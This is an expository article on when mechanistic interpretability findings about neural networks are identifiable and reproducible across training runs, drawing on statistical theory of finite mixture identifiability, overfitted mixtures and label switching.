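# When interpretability findings are identifiable and reproducible across training runs

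## What it means for a finding about a network to be identifiable

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A typical finding assigns a role to one part of a trained network, such as copying names from earlier in the text or representing refusal. Many such findings come from one analysis of one network. Another analyst using different settings might pick out different parts, and so might the original analyst after retraining the network from different random starting values. Statisticians call an answer *identifiable* when the evidence rules out every other answer. Whether a finding is identifiable is a separate question from whether it recurs when someone repeats the work.

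### What the findings are about

A language model takes in text, split into words or pieces of words (tokens), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital city of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights for each input, so they change with the prompt. A *neuron* is a unit whose activation is a single number.

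Most current language models are transformers, which work layer by layer. For each token a transformer keeps a vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update (leaving out normalisation) as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

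where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention term is a sum over *attention heads*, each of which moves information from some tokens to others. The MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron) treats each token position separately and contains neurons. In the France prompt, one head might carry information about "France" to the last position, and an MLP there might convert it into information about "Paris".

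Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for *directions*, vectors in the space of activations that stand for concepts. If the model has a direction for France, the residual stream at the word "France" should have a large component along it. The usual way to compare two directions $u$ and $v$ is *cosine similarity*,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

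which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that looks for many directions at once. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer vector $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z.$$

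Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction, and an *SAE feature* is one such column together with its entry in $z$. A common variant fixes the number of active features per token, usually at 32 to 150 according to Barez and colleagues. On the France prompt, the active features might include one for countries and another for capital cities.

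A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers think produces some behaviour. They can test it by *ablation* or *activation patching*. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for instance by replacing its activation with zeros or with its average over other prompts, and check whether "Paris" becomes less likely. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes activation patching as three runs. Researchers first run the model on the France prompt and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital city of Italy is", which yields "Rome". In the third run, they use the Italy prompt again but copy in one component's activation from the France run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that component matters to the answer. Activations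 can also be copied from the Italy run into the France run.

Patching and ablation results are easy to misread. Patching shows that changing a component is enough to shift the output on average, but other components may do the same, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Ablation can make a component that contributes to the output seem unimportant, because a backup pathway takes over and the output barely changes. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged roughly half of them open to a stronger reading than the evidence supports, giving the phrase "the circuit" as one example.

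### Identifiability and invariant claims

"The circuit" implies that there is only one. In statistics, the corresponding condition has an exact form. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown quantities in a model and $P_\theta$ for the distribution of observations that they imply. The model is identifiable if

$$\theta_1 \neq \theta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\theta_1} \neq P_{\theta_2}.$$

Unlimited observations would reveal $P_\theta$ exactly, and if $\theta$ is identifiable, $P_\theta$ determines a single $\theta$. If two values of $\theta$ produce the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them.

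Suppose an instrument reports only the product of two unknown numbers $a$ and $b$, and it reads 6. The pair could be (2, 3), (1, 6) or (−2, −3). All the pairs with product 6 form an *equivalence class*, the set of answers that fit the evidence equally well. Further readings can't settle whether $a$ equals 2, because that is true of only some pairs in the class, but every pair has two numbers of the same sign. A claim is *invariant* if it is true of every member of the class or of none, and the evidence can settle only invariant claims. Joshi and colleagues apply the same idea to a quantity that a researcher wants to measure. The quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is constant within each class and differs between classes. Measuring it then shows which class is correct, but not which member of that class.

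The rule predates the study of neural networks. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, observed that the claim that the sun's mass is greater than a million is neither true nor false until someone picks a unit, whereas the claim that it is at least ten times the earth's is true in every unit. He also gave the less obvious example of a test whose scores only rank people. Two subjects aged 7 and 12 score 3 and 7, so the younger one has the lower score divided by age (0.43 against 0.58). But changing the 3 to a 6 loses no information, because 6 is still below 7, and it raises the younger subject's ratio to 0.86, which is now the higher one. Suppes also proved that meaningful true statements can have meaningless logical consequences, so a conclusion needs checking even when its premises are sound.

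Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied the concept to interpretability by calling an explanation identifiable when it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a more explicit definition. A researcher first fixes which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation are admissible, and how to measure error. The task is identifiable if a single explanation then has the lowest expected error, up to symmetries that the researcher accepted beforehand. Renumbering the features of an SAE is a symmetry that almost anyone would accept, unlike blending them together.

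Blending is a real possibility, as an example from Joshi and colleagues makes clear. Take an autoencoder with encoder $r$ and decoder $q$, and judge it by reconstruction alone. Choose any invertible transformation $a$, and replace the encoder by $a^{-1}\circ r$ and the decoder by $q\circ a$. The two changes cancel, since

$$q(a(a^{-1}(r(x)))) = q(r(x)),$$

so the error is the same for every input. If one coordinate originally tracked speech and another music, the altered version can have two coordinates that each track a mixture, and the training objective gives no reason to prefer either version. The sparsity penalty in an SAE excludes many of these mixtures, because blending usually makes more entries nonzero. It does not guarantee a unique answer, though: several sparse solutions can still reach similar scores.

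Non-uniqueness also comes from how the question is posed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model that approximates a circuit's output. Under that definition, the interpretation changes with the level of abstraction, and every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so asking for "the" interpretation makes sense only once the level is fixed. Uniqueness also depends on which experiments are available. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which are equivalent if we can only look at them and weigh them, but not if we also have a magnet.

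How unique an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that identifying the subspace that holds a group of related concepts may be enough for steering a model's behaviour, while editing its knowledge requires identifying the individual elements. Some researchers would set uniqueness aside and judge explanations by their usefulness on practical tasks. But any explanation in the class may succeed on a set of test prompts, and explanations that match on those prompts can differ on new ones. This objection seems strong when someone relies on an explanation outside the test conditions, and weak for exploratory work.

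### Four ways to repeat a finding

For very small networks, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many fit the criteria. For larger networks, they mostly have to repeat the work and check whether they get the same findings.

The easiest way to repeat a finding is to analyse the same network again. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and a standard task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. He varied seven analytic choices, such as the method of ablation and the score for judging a circuit, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. From each circuit he derived a short statement about its size and the layers where it mainly lies. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of analyses, and the median pair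 of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late ones. Part of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When size is held fixed and the statement covers only the layers, the disagreement falls to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same size. The circuits therefore do carry information, but the study covers only one model and one task, so it cannot show how general the problem is.

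A researcher can also keep the network fixed and retrain only the SAE or *probe* (a simple classifier that predicts some property from activations). SAEs that differ only in their *seed*, the number that sets the random choices of a training run, can learn substantially different features from the same activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that do not recur individually across runs together span subspaces that do recur.

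Retraining the network itself from a new seed takes far more compute, and few people do it. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on studying how networks train, argues that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it exists under another seed. It cites Rivière and Trott (2025), who found that the attention heads most responsible for working out which sense of an ambiguous word applies were in different layers depending on the seed.

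The last option is to change the model's size, for example from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. "The same finding" then needs a careful definition, because a head in the smaller model has no exact counterpart in a model with more layers and heads.

A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that ablating the sixth head in layer 9 stops a model from answering "Paris". Repeating the ablation on the same weights and prompts will give the same result. After retraining from a new seed, the sixth head in layer 9 may do something unrelated, while a head in layer 7 carries the country's name to the last position. The claim about that particular head is then false of the new model, but the looser claim that some head carries the country's name to the last position is still true.

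### Why repetitions fail, and what a success proves

Two runs may disagree because the evidence fits several answers equally well and would still do so with unlimited data, which is non-identifiability in the strict sense. They may also disagree because training does not reliably reach the one best answer, whether because it stops early, settles in a poor solution or has too little data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly distinguishes non-identifiability from estimation error, which covers variance across seeds, datasets and settings.

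More data, longer training or picking the best of many runs can help when a single best answer exists, but not when several answers are tied. Breaking a tie requires a narrower class of admissible explanations or new experiments that separate the candidates. Asking fewer questions can only make the tie worse. Some ties reflect real redundancy in the network. For example, Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that each reproduced a tiny network's behaviour perfectly. It can be hard to tell whether answers are tied or training has missed a single best one. If two SAEs end with clearly different losses, at least the worse one has not reached the optimum. If their losses are nearly equal, they may be tied, or both may have missed a better solution.

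Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it can come from the method. A method that always breaks ties the same way will return the same member of an equivalence class on every run, and a method can also make the same mistake every time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found "active" regions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with entirely random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe on its activations predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but a random network's activations still carry some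 information about the input words, and a probe can learn from that. Fresh random weights would presumably give much the same result, so the finding could replicate very well even though it would be wrong to conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

### Universality

Running new analyses or retraining the analysis tools tests a claim about one network. Retraining the network itself or changing its size provides evidence about a broader hypothesis, *universality*, that networks that learn similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, possibly in different internal forms, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support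 the weak form, but that the case for the strong form relies on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

Researchers did many of the founding studies of features and circuits on toy or small models. Rai and colleagues note that if those findings are universal, they may carry over to the largest models; otherwise, people will have to interpret each new model separately.

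## When a mixture model's components can be recovered

Statisticians asked when hidden parts can be recovered from their sum long before anyone trained a language model, and the standard case is the *finite mixture*. In a finite mixture, chance picks one of $k$ components and then draws an observation from it. The analyst sees the observation but not which component it came from. If component $j$ has weight $\pi_j$ (the probability of picking it) and distribution $f(x\mid\theta_j)$, the observations follow the weighted sum

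$$p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j f(x\mid\theta_j).$$

The lengths of fish in a catch with two species might follow a weighted sum of two bell curves, one per species. With enough fish, an analyst can estimate this sum, $p$, as precisely as they like. The mixture is identifiable if only one set of weights and components adds up to $p$. Renumbering the components doesn't change the sum, so sets that differ only in order count as the same. Statisticians handle this ambiguity with relabelling methods.

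### The linear independence criterion

If the components can be anything at all, they are not identifiable. An analyst could cut $p$ in two at any point and call each piece a component. To get further, they have to assume that the components belong to some family, such as the normal (Gaussian) distributions. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that finite mixtures of normal distributions are identifiable, and likewise finite mixtures of gamma distributions. Yakowitz and Spragins found the exact criterion in 1968. As Yakowitz (1969), in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*, puts it, a family's finite mixtures are identifiable if and only if its members are linearly independent. That is, for any finite set of different members $F_1,\dots,F_m$,

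$$c_1F_1+\dots+c_mF_m=0 \;\Rightarrow\; c_1=\dots=c_m=0.$$

If two different mixtures have the same sum, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of the components that equals zero, with some nonzero coefficients. To prove the converse, Tallis and Chesson (1982), in *Identifiability of Mixtures*, start from such a combination and move the negative terms to the other side of the equation. Every distribution has total probability 1, so the coefficients on each side must have the same total. Dividing both sides by that total gives two different mixtures with the same sum.

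The components of a mixture of uniform distributions can't always be recovered, because a uniform distribution from 0 to 2 is also an equal mixture of one from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 2. Holzmann, Munk and Gneiting give a less obvious example in *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions*. A triangular density centred on 0 with half-width 1 is exactly a mixture of three narrower triangles: two of half-width 2/3, centred on 1/3 and −1/3, with weight 4/9 each, and one of half-width 1/3, centred on 0, with weight 1/9. Since the two densities are identical, no amount of data could distinguish one triangle from three.

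Different normal densities are linearly independent because of their tails. If a finite linear combination of them equals zero everywhere, the density with the largest variance (or, if several tie, the largest mean among those) must have a coefficient of zero, because far enough to the right it is vastly larger than the others and they can't cancel it. Repeating the argument with the remaining densities shows that every coefficient is zero. The result holds only for finite mixtures. For example, a normal distribution with variance 2 is also an infinite mixture of normals with variance 1 whose means are normally distributed with variance 1.

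### How many tosses identify a box of coins

A mixture of coins fails the linear independence test when each coin is tossed once, but it becomes identifiable with more tosses per coin. Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. Someone draws a coin, tosses it once, records the result and puts it back. Heads comes up half the time, as it would with a box of fair coins, so even a million repetitions would not distinguish the two boxes.

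Tossing each coin twice before putting it back rules out the fair coins, since two heads now come up with probability 0.34 instead of 0.25. But a box in which 36% of coins have a heads probability of 0.1 and 64% have 0.725 gives the same results as the original box for two tosses. A third toss separates them:

| Contents of the box | 1 head in 1 toss | 2 in 2 | 3 in 3 | 4 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
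| All fair | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Half 0.2, half 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.340 | 0.260 | 0.206 |
| 36% 0.1, 64% 0.725 | 0.500 | 0.340 | 0.244 | 0.177 |
| 18% always tails, 64% fair, 18% always heads | 0.500 | 0.340 | 0.260 | 0.220 |

The probability of $n$ heads in $n$ tosses is the average of $q^n$ over the box, where $q$ is a coin's heads probability. These averages, the moments of $q$, determine everything we can learn from the tosses. A box with $k$ kinds of coin has $2k-1$ unknowns ($k$ heads probabilities and $k-1$ free weights), and $n$ tosses per coin give $n$ moments. The condition for identifiability is indeed $n \ge 2k-1$. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) credit this result to Teicher in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*.

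This condition only excludes alternatives with at most $k$ kinds of coin. The last box in the table has three kinds, and it matches the original on three tosses but differs on the fourth. This is consistent with a stronger result that Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher also describe, in which $2k$ draws per item rule out every other finite mixture, however many components it has. It therefore takes less evidence to show that an explanation is the only one with two parts than to show that it is the only one of any size.

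### Three views of the same item

Tosses of one coin are examples of *views*, which are separate measurements of the same item that are independent once we know which component the item belongs to. Views can also be different kinds of measurement, such as a patient's results on three different medical tests. Kruskal proved in the 1970s that three views are often enough to identify the components.

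Suppose there are $r$ hidden classes. For each view $j$, write a matrix $M_j$ whose row $i$ lists the probabilities of the view's possible outcomes in class $i$. The *Kruskal rank* $I_j$ is the largest number such that every set of $I_j$ rows is linearly independent. If every class has positive weight and

$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2r+2,$$

then the distribution of the three views determines all the weights and probabilities, up to the order of the classes. In the coin example there are two classes, and each toss has the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), whose Kruskal rank is 2. The sum is 6, which is exactly $2r+2$.

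Two views are not enough because their joint probabilities form an ordinary matrix, $M_1^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(\pi)M_2$. One can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors without changing the product, much as one can blend an autoencoder's coordinates without changing its output. A third view removes this freedom. Rhodes (2013), in *A Concise Proof of Kruskal's Theorem on Tensor Decomposition*, builds his proof on an idea that we can try out on the coins. Let $A$ hold the joint probabilities of the first two tosses, and let $S$ hold the same probabilities with the added requirement that the third toss is heads:

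$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.34&0.16\\0.16&0.34\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0.26&0.08\\0.08&0.08\end{pmatrix},\qquad SA^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.84&-0.16\\0.16&0.16\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $SA^{-1}$ are 0.8 and 0.2, the heads probabilities of the two kinds of coin. Many pairs of factors reproduce $A$, but only one pair (up to order and scale) reproduces both $A$ and $S$, because a matrix with distinct eigenvalues determines its eigenvectors. Kruskal's condition is sufficient for identifiability but not necessary.

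Assumptions about the components can reduce the number of views needed. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher give the example of topic modelling, where each document has one hidden topic and each topic is a distribution over words. With no assumption about the topics, ruling out every alternative to a ten-topic model requires documents of 20 words. If every set of seven topics is linearly independent, four words are enough. For normal mixtures in several dimensions, Ransford (2024) reports in *A Cramér–Wold theorem for mixtures* that projections onto a fixed, finite set of lines are enough to tell two mixtures apart. The number of lines depends only on the dimension and the total number of normal components.

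### Identifiable except in special cases

Many useful models are not identifiable for every setting of their parameters. If two classes in a mixture have the same distribution, for example, we can move weight from one to the other without changing the distribution of the data. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, argue that a weaker property is enough for most data analysis. A model is *generically* identifiable if the parameter settings where identifiability fails form a set of measure zero, like a line drawn on a square. A point picked uniformly at random from the square has probability zero of landing on the line.

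They apply this idea to classes described by yes-or-no features. With $r$ classes and $p$ features that are independent within each class, the parameters are generically identifiable, up to order, if

$$p\ge 2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Eight classes need only 7 features, and a thousand need 21. The proof sorts the features into three groups and treats each group as one view, to which Kruskal's theorem applies. Three yes-or-no features together have eight possible outcomes, so a group quickly gains enough outcomes to separate the classes. Repeated tosses of the same coin are less informative (three tosses give only four possible counts of heads), which is why eight kinds of coin need 15 tosses.

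Having at least as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee that a mixture model's parameters can be recovered. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Goodman with three classes and four yes-or-no features. The model has 14 parameters and the distribution of the features has 15 free numbers, but as the parameters vary, the distributions they produce fill only 13 dimensions. We can therefore always change the parameters in at least one direction without changing the distribution.

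A proof of generic identifiability, which allows exceptions on a set of parameters of measure zero, may not cover a structured model, because the model's constraints can place all of its parameters in that set. *Parameter identifiability in a class of random graph mixture models* (2010) proves generic identifiability for networks whose nodes belong to three or more hidden groups, where the chance of a link between two nodes depends on their groups. One condition of the proof is that the link probabilities all differ. The affiliation model, a popular special case, always violates this condition because it has just one probability for links within groups and another for links between groups, so it needed separate proofs.

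### Too many components

Kruskal's theorem and the generic results built on it assume that the analyst knows the number of classes. Analysts often don't, and may deliberately choose more classes than they expect to need. Rousseau and Mengersen (2011), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, describe two ways a model with too many components can still match the true distribution exactly. The extra components can have zero weight, in which case their parameters can take any value, or they can duplicate a real component and share its weight in any proportion.

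Suppose the data come from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and we fit two components with variance 1, means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and weights $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. The fit is perfect if both means are 0, whatever $\pi$ is. It is also perfect if $\pi=1$ and $\mu_1=0$, whatever $\mu_2$ is, or if $\pi=0$ and $\mu_2=0$, whatever $\mu_1$ is. This doesn't contradict Teicher's theorem, since all these settings describe the same single component once we drop empty ones and merge duplicates. But the equally good parameter values form whole lines. Standard estimation theory assumes one best point from which the fit gets worse in every direction, and a model that breaks this assumption is called singular.

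The estimates also converge more slowly. With the right number of components, the error in the component parameters normally shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. Chen (1995), in *Optimal Rate of Convergence for Finite Mixture Models*, gave $n^{-1/4}$ as the best possible rate when the number is unknown. To see where this comes from, replace a component $f$ by two equal halves shifted by $h$ in opposite directions:

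$$\tfrac12 f(x-h)+\tfrac12 f(x+h)\approx f(x)+\tfrac{h^2}{2}f''(x).$$

Because the shifts cancel, the overall distribution changes only by about $h^2$. With $n$ observations we can detect changes of about $n^{-1/2}$, so we can detect the split only when $h$ is larger than about $n^{-1/4}$.

Chen's rate stood for some twenty years before Heinrich and Kahn (2018), in *Strong Identifiability and Optimal Minimax Rates for Finite Mixture Estimation*, showed that it was too optimistic. It holds for any one fixed true mixture, but not uniformly over all the mixtures close to it. Their counterexample splits a component in two ways. One puts equal weights at $-2h$ and $2h$, and the other puts weight 4/5 at $-h$ and 1/5 at $4h$. As in the coin problem, the two mixtures agree on their first two moments, since both splits have mean 0 and variance $4h^2$. They first differ in the third moment, so the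 distributions differ only by about $h^3$. The corrected rate is $n^{-1/(4(m-m_0)+2)}$ for a model with up to $m$ components near a true mixture with $m_0$.

Components can be even harder to estimate when each has more free parameters. Ho and Nguyen (2016), in *Convergence Rates of Parameter Estimation for Some Weakly Identifiable Finite Mixtures*, studied normal mixtures in which both the means and the variances are unknown. Splitting a component in two widens the distribution slightly, but reducing the variance of each half narrows it again, and the two effects cancel to a high order. Ho and Nguyen call such models weakly identifiable, meaning that the components are unique in principle but very hard to estimate.

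| Model | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Right number of components | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| One unknown per component, one extra component, fixed truth | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| Same, worst case among nearby truths | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| One unknown per component, two extra components, worst case | $n^{-1/10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Normal with unknown means and variances, one extra component | $n^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
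| Same, two extra components | $n^{-1/12}$ | 4,096 times |

The last two rates ignore logarithmic factors and apply to maximum likelihood, the usual method, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. In all these cases, the error in the estimated overall distribution still shrinks at about $n^{-1/2}$, so a model can predict new observations very well while its individual components are far from the truth.

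One remedy is to use fewer components. Heinrich and Kahn show that if we choose the smallest number of components that doesn't clearly fail to fit the data, the error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ for any fixed true mixture. But it may take an enormous sample to reach that rate. In their example, two mixtures of three components agree on their first four moments, and moving the components ten times closer together requires $10^{10}$ times as much data to tell the mixtures apart. They suggest that experimenters who can choose what to measure should pick something that puts the components further apart, even if that means collecting fewer data points.

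Bayesian statisticians can instead keep the extra components and choose a prior (a distribution over parameters, set before seeing the data) that pushes their weights toward zero. Rousseau and Mengersen consider priors in which the weight $\pi_j$ has density proportional to $\pi_j^{\alpha_j-1}$ near zero, so a small $\alpha_j$ puts more probability on tiny weights. Let $d$ be the number of free parameters in each component. If every $\alpha_j$ is below $d/2$, the extra components' weights shrink toward zero as data accumulate. If every $\alpha_j$ is above $d/2$, two or more components tend to merge and share the weight, and which ones merge can vary. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, $d/2=1$, so the common choice of a flat prior on the weights ($\alpha_j=1$) is exactly on the boundary.

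The influence of a prior normally fades as data accumulate, but here it persists because empty and duplicate components fit the data equally well, so only the prior determines which are chosen. It picks the sparsest description, which is sensible, but the data are not evidence for that choice.

*Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (van Havre, White and colleagues, 2015) describes a practical difficulty in choosing the prior. A prior weak enough for the usual sampling algorithms to explore freely can leave extra components that look like small real ones, but one strong enough to empty them leaves separate peaks of probability that the algorithms have difficulty moving between. The paper's solution is to run 25 to 30 linked samplers with different priors and let them exchange states. *Repulsive Mixtures* (2012) develops a model that discourages components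 from sitting close together, partly because overlapping components are hard to interpret.

### From mixtures to learned units

An SAE resembles an overfitted mixture in some ways. If its dictionary is larger than the activations require, some entries may go unused and others may split one direction between them, and many such dictionaries could reconstruct the activations about equally well. The slow rates for mixtures are therefore a reason not to take low reconstruction error as evidence that the individual features are right. Interventions such as activation patching are the counterpart of extra views. They can distinguish explanations that agree on ordinary prompts, just as a third toss distinguishes two boxes of coins.

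However, these theorems do not apply directly to neural networks. Each observation in a mixture comes from a single component, whereas an activation vector is usually a sum of several active features. Uniqueness results for such sums come from the theory of sparse dictionaries instead. A network's layers are also not independent views of a hidden concept, because each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer. Finally, a trained network is not a random draw from its parameter space, and training could favour the kind of symmetric or repetitive solutions that generic results exclude.

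The more basic difference is that the theorems assume the data come from $k$ components of a known family, but for a trained network nobody knows the right family or the right number of features, or whether there is a right number. A unique solution wouldn't settle these questions. For example, if we fit normal components to measurements from one population with a skewed distribution, we may well need two or more to get a good fit. Their weights and means can be identifiable, and every repetition with enough data may return the same values, even though the population has no subgroups.

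## Label switching and how statisticians undo it

A mixture model's components have no inherent order, so the order in which fitting software stores them can change between runs or during one. Statisticians call this *label switching*. The same problem arises when comparing neurons or SAE features across training runs.

### Why the average component can describe nothing

A Bayesian analysis combines the prior with the data to give a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters. If the prior treats all components alike, renumbering them leaves the posterior unchanged. There are $k! = k\times(k-1)\times\dots\times 1$ ways to number $k$ components, so every peak of the posterior belongs to a set of $k!$ copies that differ only in numbering. There are 2 copies for two components and 720 for six.

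Suppose the data clearly support two components, centred at 0 and 4. The posterior then has one peak at (0, 4) and another at (4, 0). Analysts usually explore a posterior with a *sampler*, an algorithm that draws parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability, and a good sampler spends half its time at each peak. The average for component 1 is then

$$\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times 4=2,$$

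and the average for component 2 is also 2, which describes neither component. Drawing more samples only brings both averages closer to 2.

*Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem* (Jasra, Holmes and Stephens, 2005) shows this with measurements of 1,000 crabs that Karl Pearson analysed in 1894 as a mixture of two normal distributions. Averaged over the samples, the two components had the same mean, and almost every crab had a probability near one half of belonging to either. These averages concealed two distinct peaks in the samples.

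A sampler that switches only occasionally is more misleading. If it spends 70% of its time at (0, 4) and the rest at (4, 0), the averages are 1.2 and 2.8, which look like two real components. *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues, 2015) compares samplers that switch labels freely, once or never. Switching freely gives a correct but uninformative answer about the difference between the components, and switching once gives a wrong one. The sampler that never switches gives a useful answer but explores only part of the posterior.

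### Switching as a sign of exploration

Since the posterior has $k!$ equal copies of each peak, a sampler that never switches labels hasn't explored all of it. Jasra and colleagues generated 100 data points from four well-separated normal distributions and ran the Gibbs sampler, a standard method that updates a few unknowns at a time. After 150,000 iterations, it had found the four means but visited only one of the 24 copies. A sampler that temporarily flattened the posterior to make moving between peaks easier reached 22 of them.

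A sampler that cannot reach the relabeled copies of a solution loses no information by missing them, but it may also be unable to reach a different explanation of the data. Stephens (1997), in *Bayesian Methods for Mixtures of Normal Distributions*, gives an example with the speeds of 82 galaxies. A three-component model usually placed its means near 10, 20 and 23 (in thousands of km/s), and the last two sometimes switched labels. For about 300 iterations, however, the sampler replaced the components near 20 and 23 with one near 21 and another at 30 or above. Renumbering the components cannot turn one of these solutions into the other.

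Shuffling the labels at random after every step forces a sampler to switch. The sampler will then visit every copy, but the switching is no longer evidence of exploration. Similarly, retraining a neural network from a new seed gives interchangeable neurons new random starting weights, so a role that moves from neuron 12 to neuron 305 does not show that training found a different solution.

### Ordering constraints

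The simplest remedy is to sort the components in every draw, such as by their means. In the example above, (4, 0) becomes (0, 4), and the averages become 0 and 4. Statisticians can do this after sampling, and it amounts to using a prior that allows only one ordering.

Sorting components by their means works when the means are far apart compared with the uncertainty about each one. If their ranges overlap, sorting can give the same component different labels in different draws. For example, if a narrow component and a wide one are both centred at 0, small random differences determine which has the lower mean in a given draw, so "the component with the lower mean" is sometimes the narrow one and sometimes the wide one. Sorting by width would solve this case, but other cases need other rules, and with many parameters per component there may be no suitable rule.

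Jasra and colleagues fitted six components to the galaxy data and compared sorting with a relabelling algorithm by Stephens. For the four middle components, sorting gave average means of 16.5, 19.9, 22.2 and 25.6, and the algorithm gave 19.0, 19.9, 22.7 and 22.9. Sorting spread out components that were close together, because the smallest of several noisy values tends to be too small and the largest too large.

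Sperrin, Jaki and Wit (2009), in *Probabilistic relabelling strategies for the label switching problem in Bayesian mixture models*, measured this effect in simulations. When the true means were 0 and 0.1, the estimates averaged −0.60 and 0.67 with sorting and −0.22 and 0.27 with Stephens's algorithm. But when the true means were 0 and 2, with 50 observations, they averaged −0.02 and 1.90 with sorting and 0.64 and 1.24 with Stephens's algorithm. None of the seven methods compared was best in every setting.

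### Relabelling by agreement

Stephens's algorithm, which he published in 2000, compares draws by how they classify the data. Each draw implies a table of probabilities $p_{ij}$ that data point $i$ belongs to component $j$. Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, a guide to software for relabelling, gives the steps:

1. Choose a starting numbering for every draw.
2. Average the tables over all draws to get a table $q_{ij}$.
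3. Renumber each draw to minimise $\sum_i\sum_j p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its table and the average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total stops falling.

Suppose one draw gives three data points probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of belonging to component 1, and another gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. Swapping the labels in the second draw changes its values to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which are close to the first draw's. But the algorithm won't find this swap if it starts from the original labels, because the averages are then 0.55, 0.45 and 0.5, and each draw is slightly closer to them as it stands than with its labels swapped. Analysts therefore run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the best result. The algorithm also has to store a full table for every draw, which takes a lot of memory.

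On the crab data, the algorithm clearly separated the two components and numbered them as sorting by the mean would. Jasra and colleagues regard relabelling algorithms as an automatic way of finding an ordering constraint. The constraint depends on the chosen measure of agreement, so it is an added assumption.

A *pivot* method compares every draw with one reference, usually the most probable draw, and chooses the numbering that brings each draw's parameters closest to it. This is simple, but the reference represents only one explanation of the data. If the posterior contains another, the method still matches that explanation's draws to the reference, and the resulting numbering may be a poor fit.

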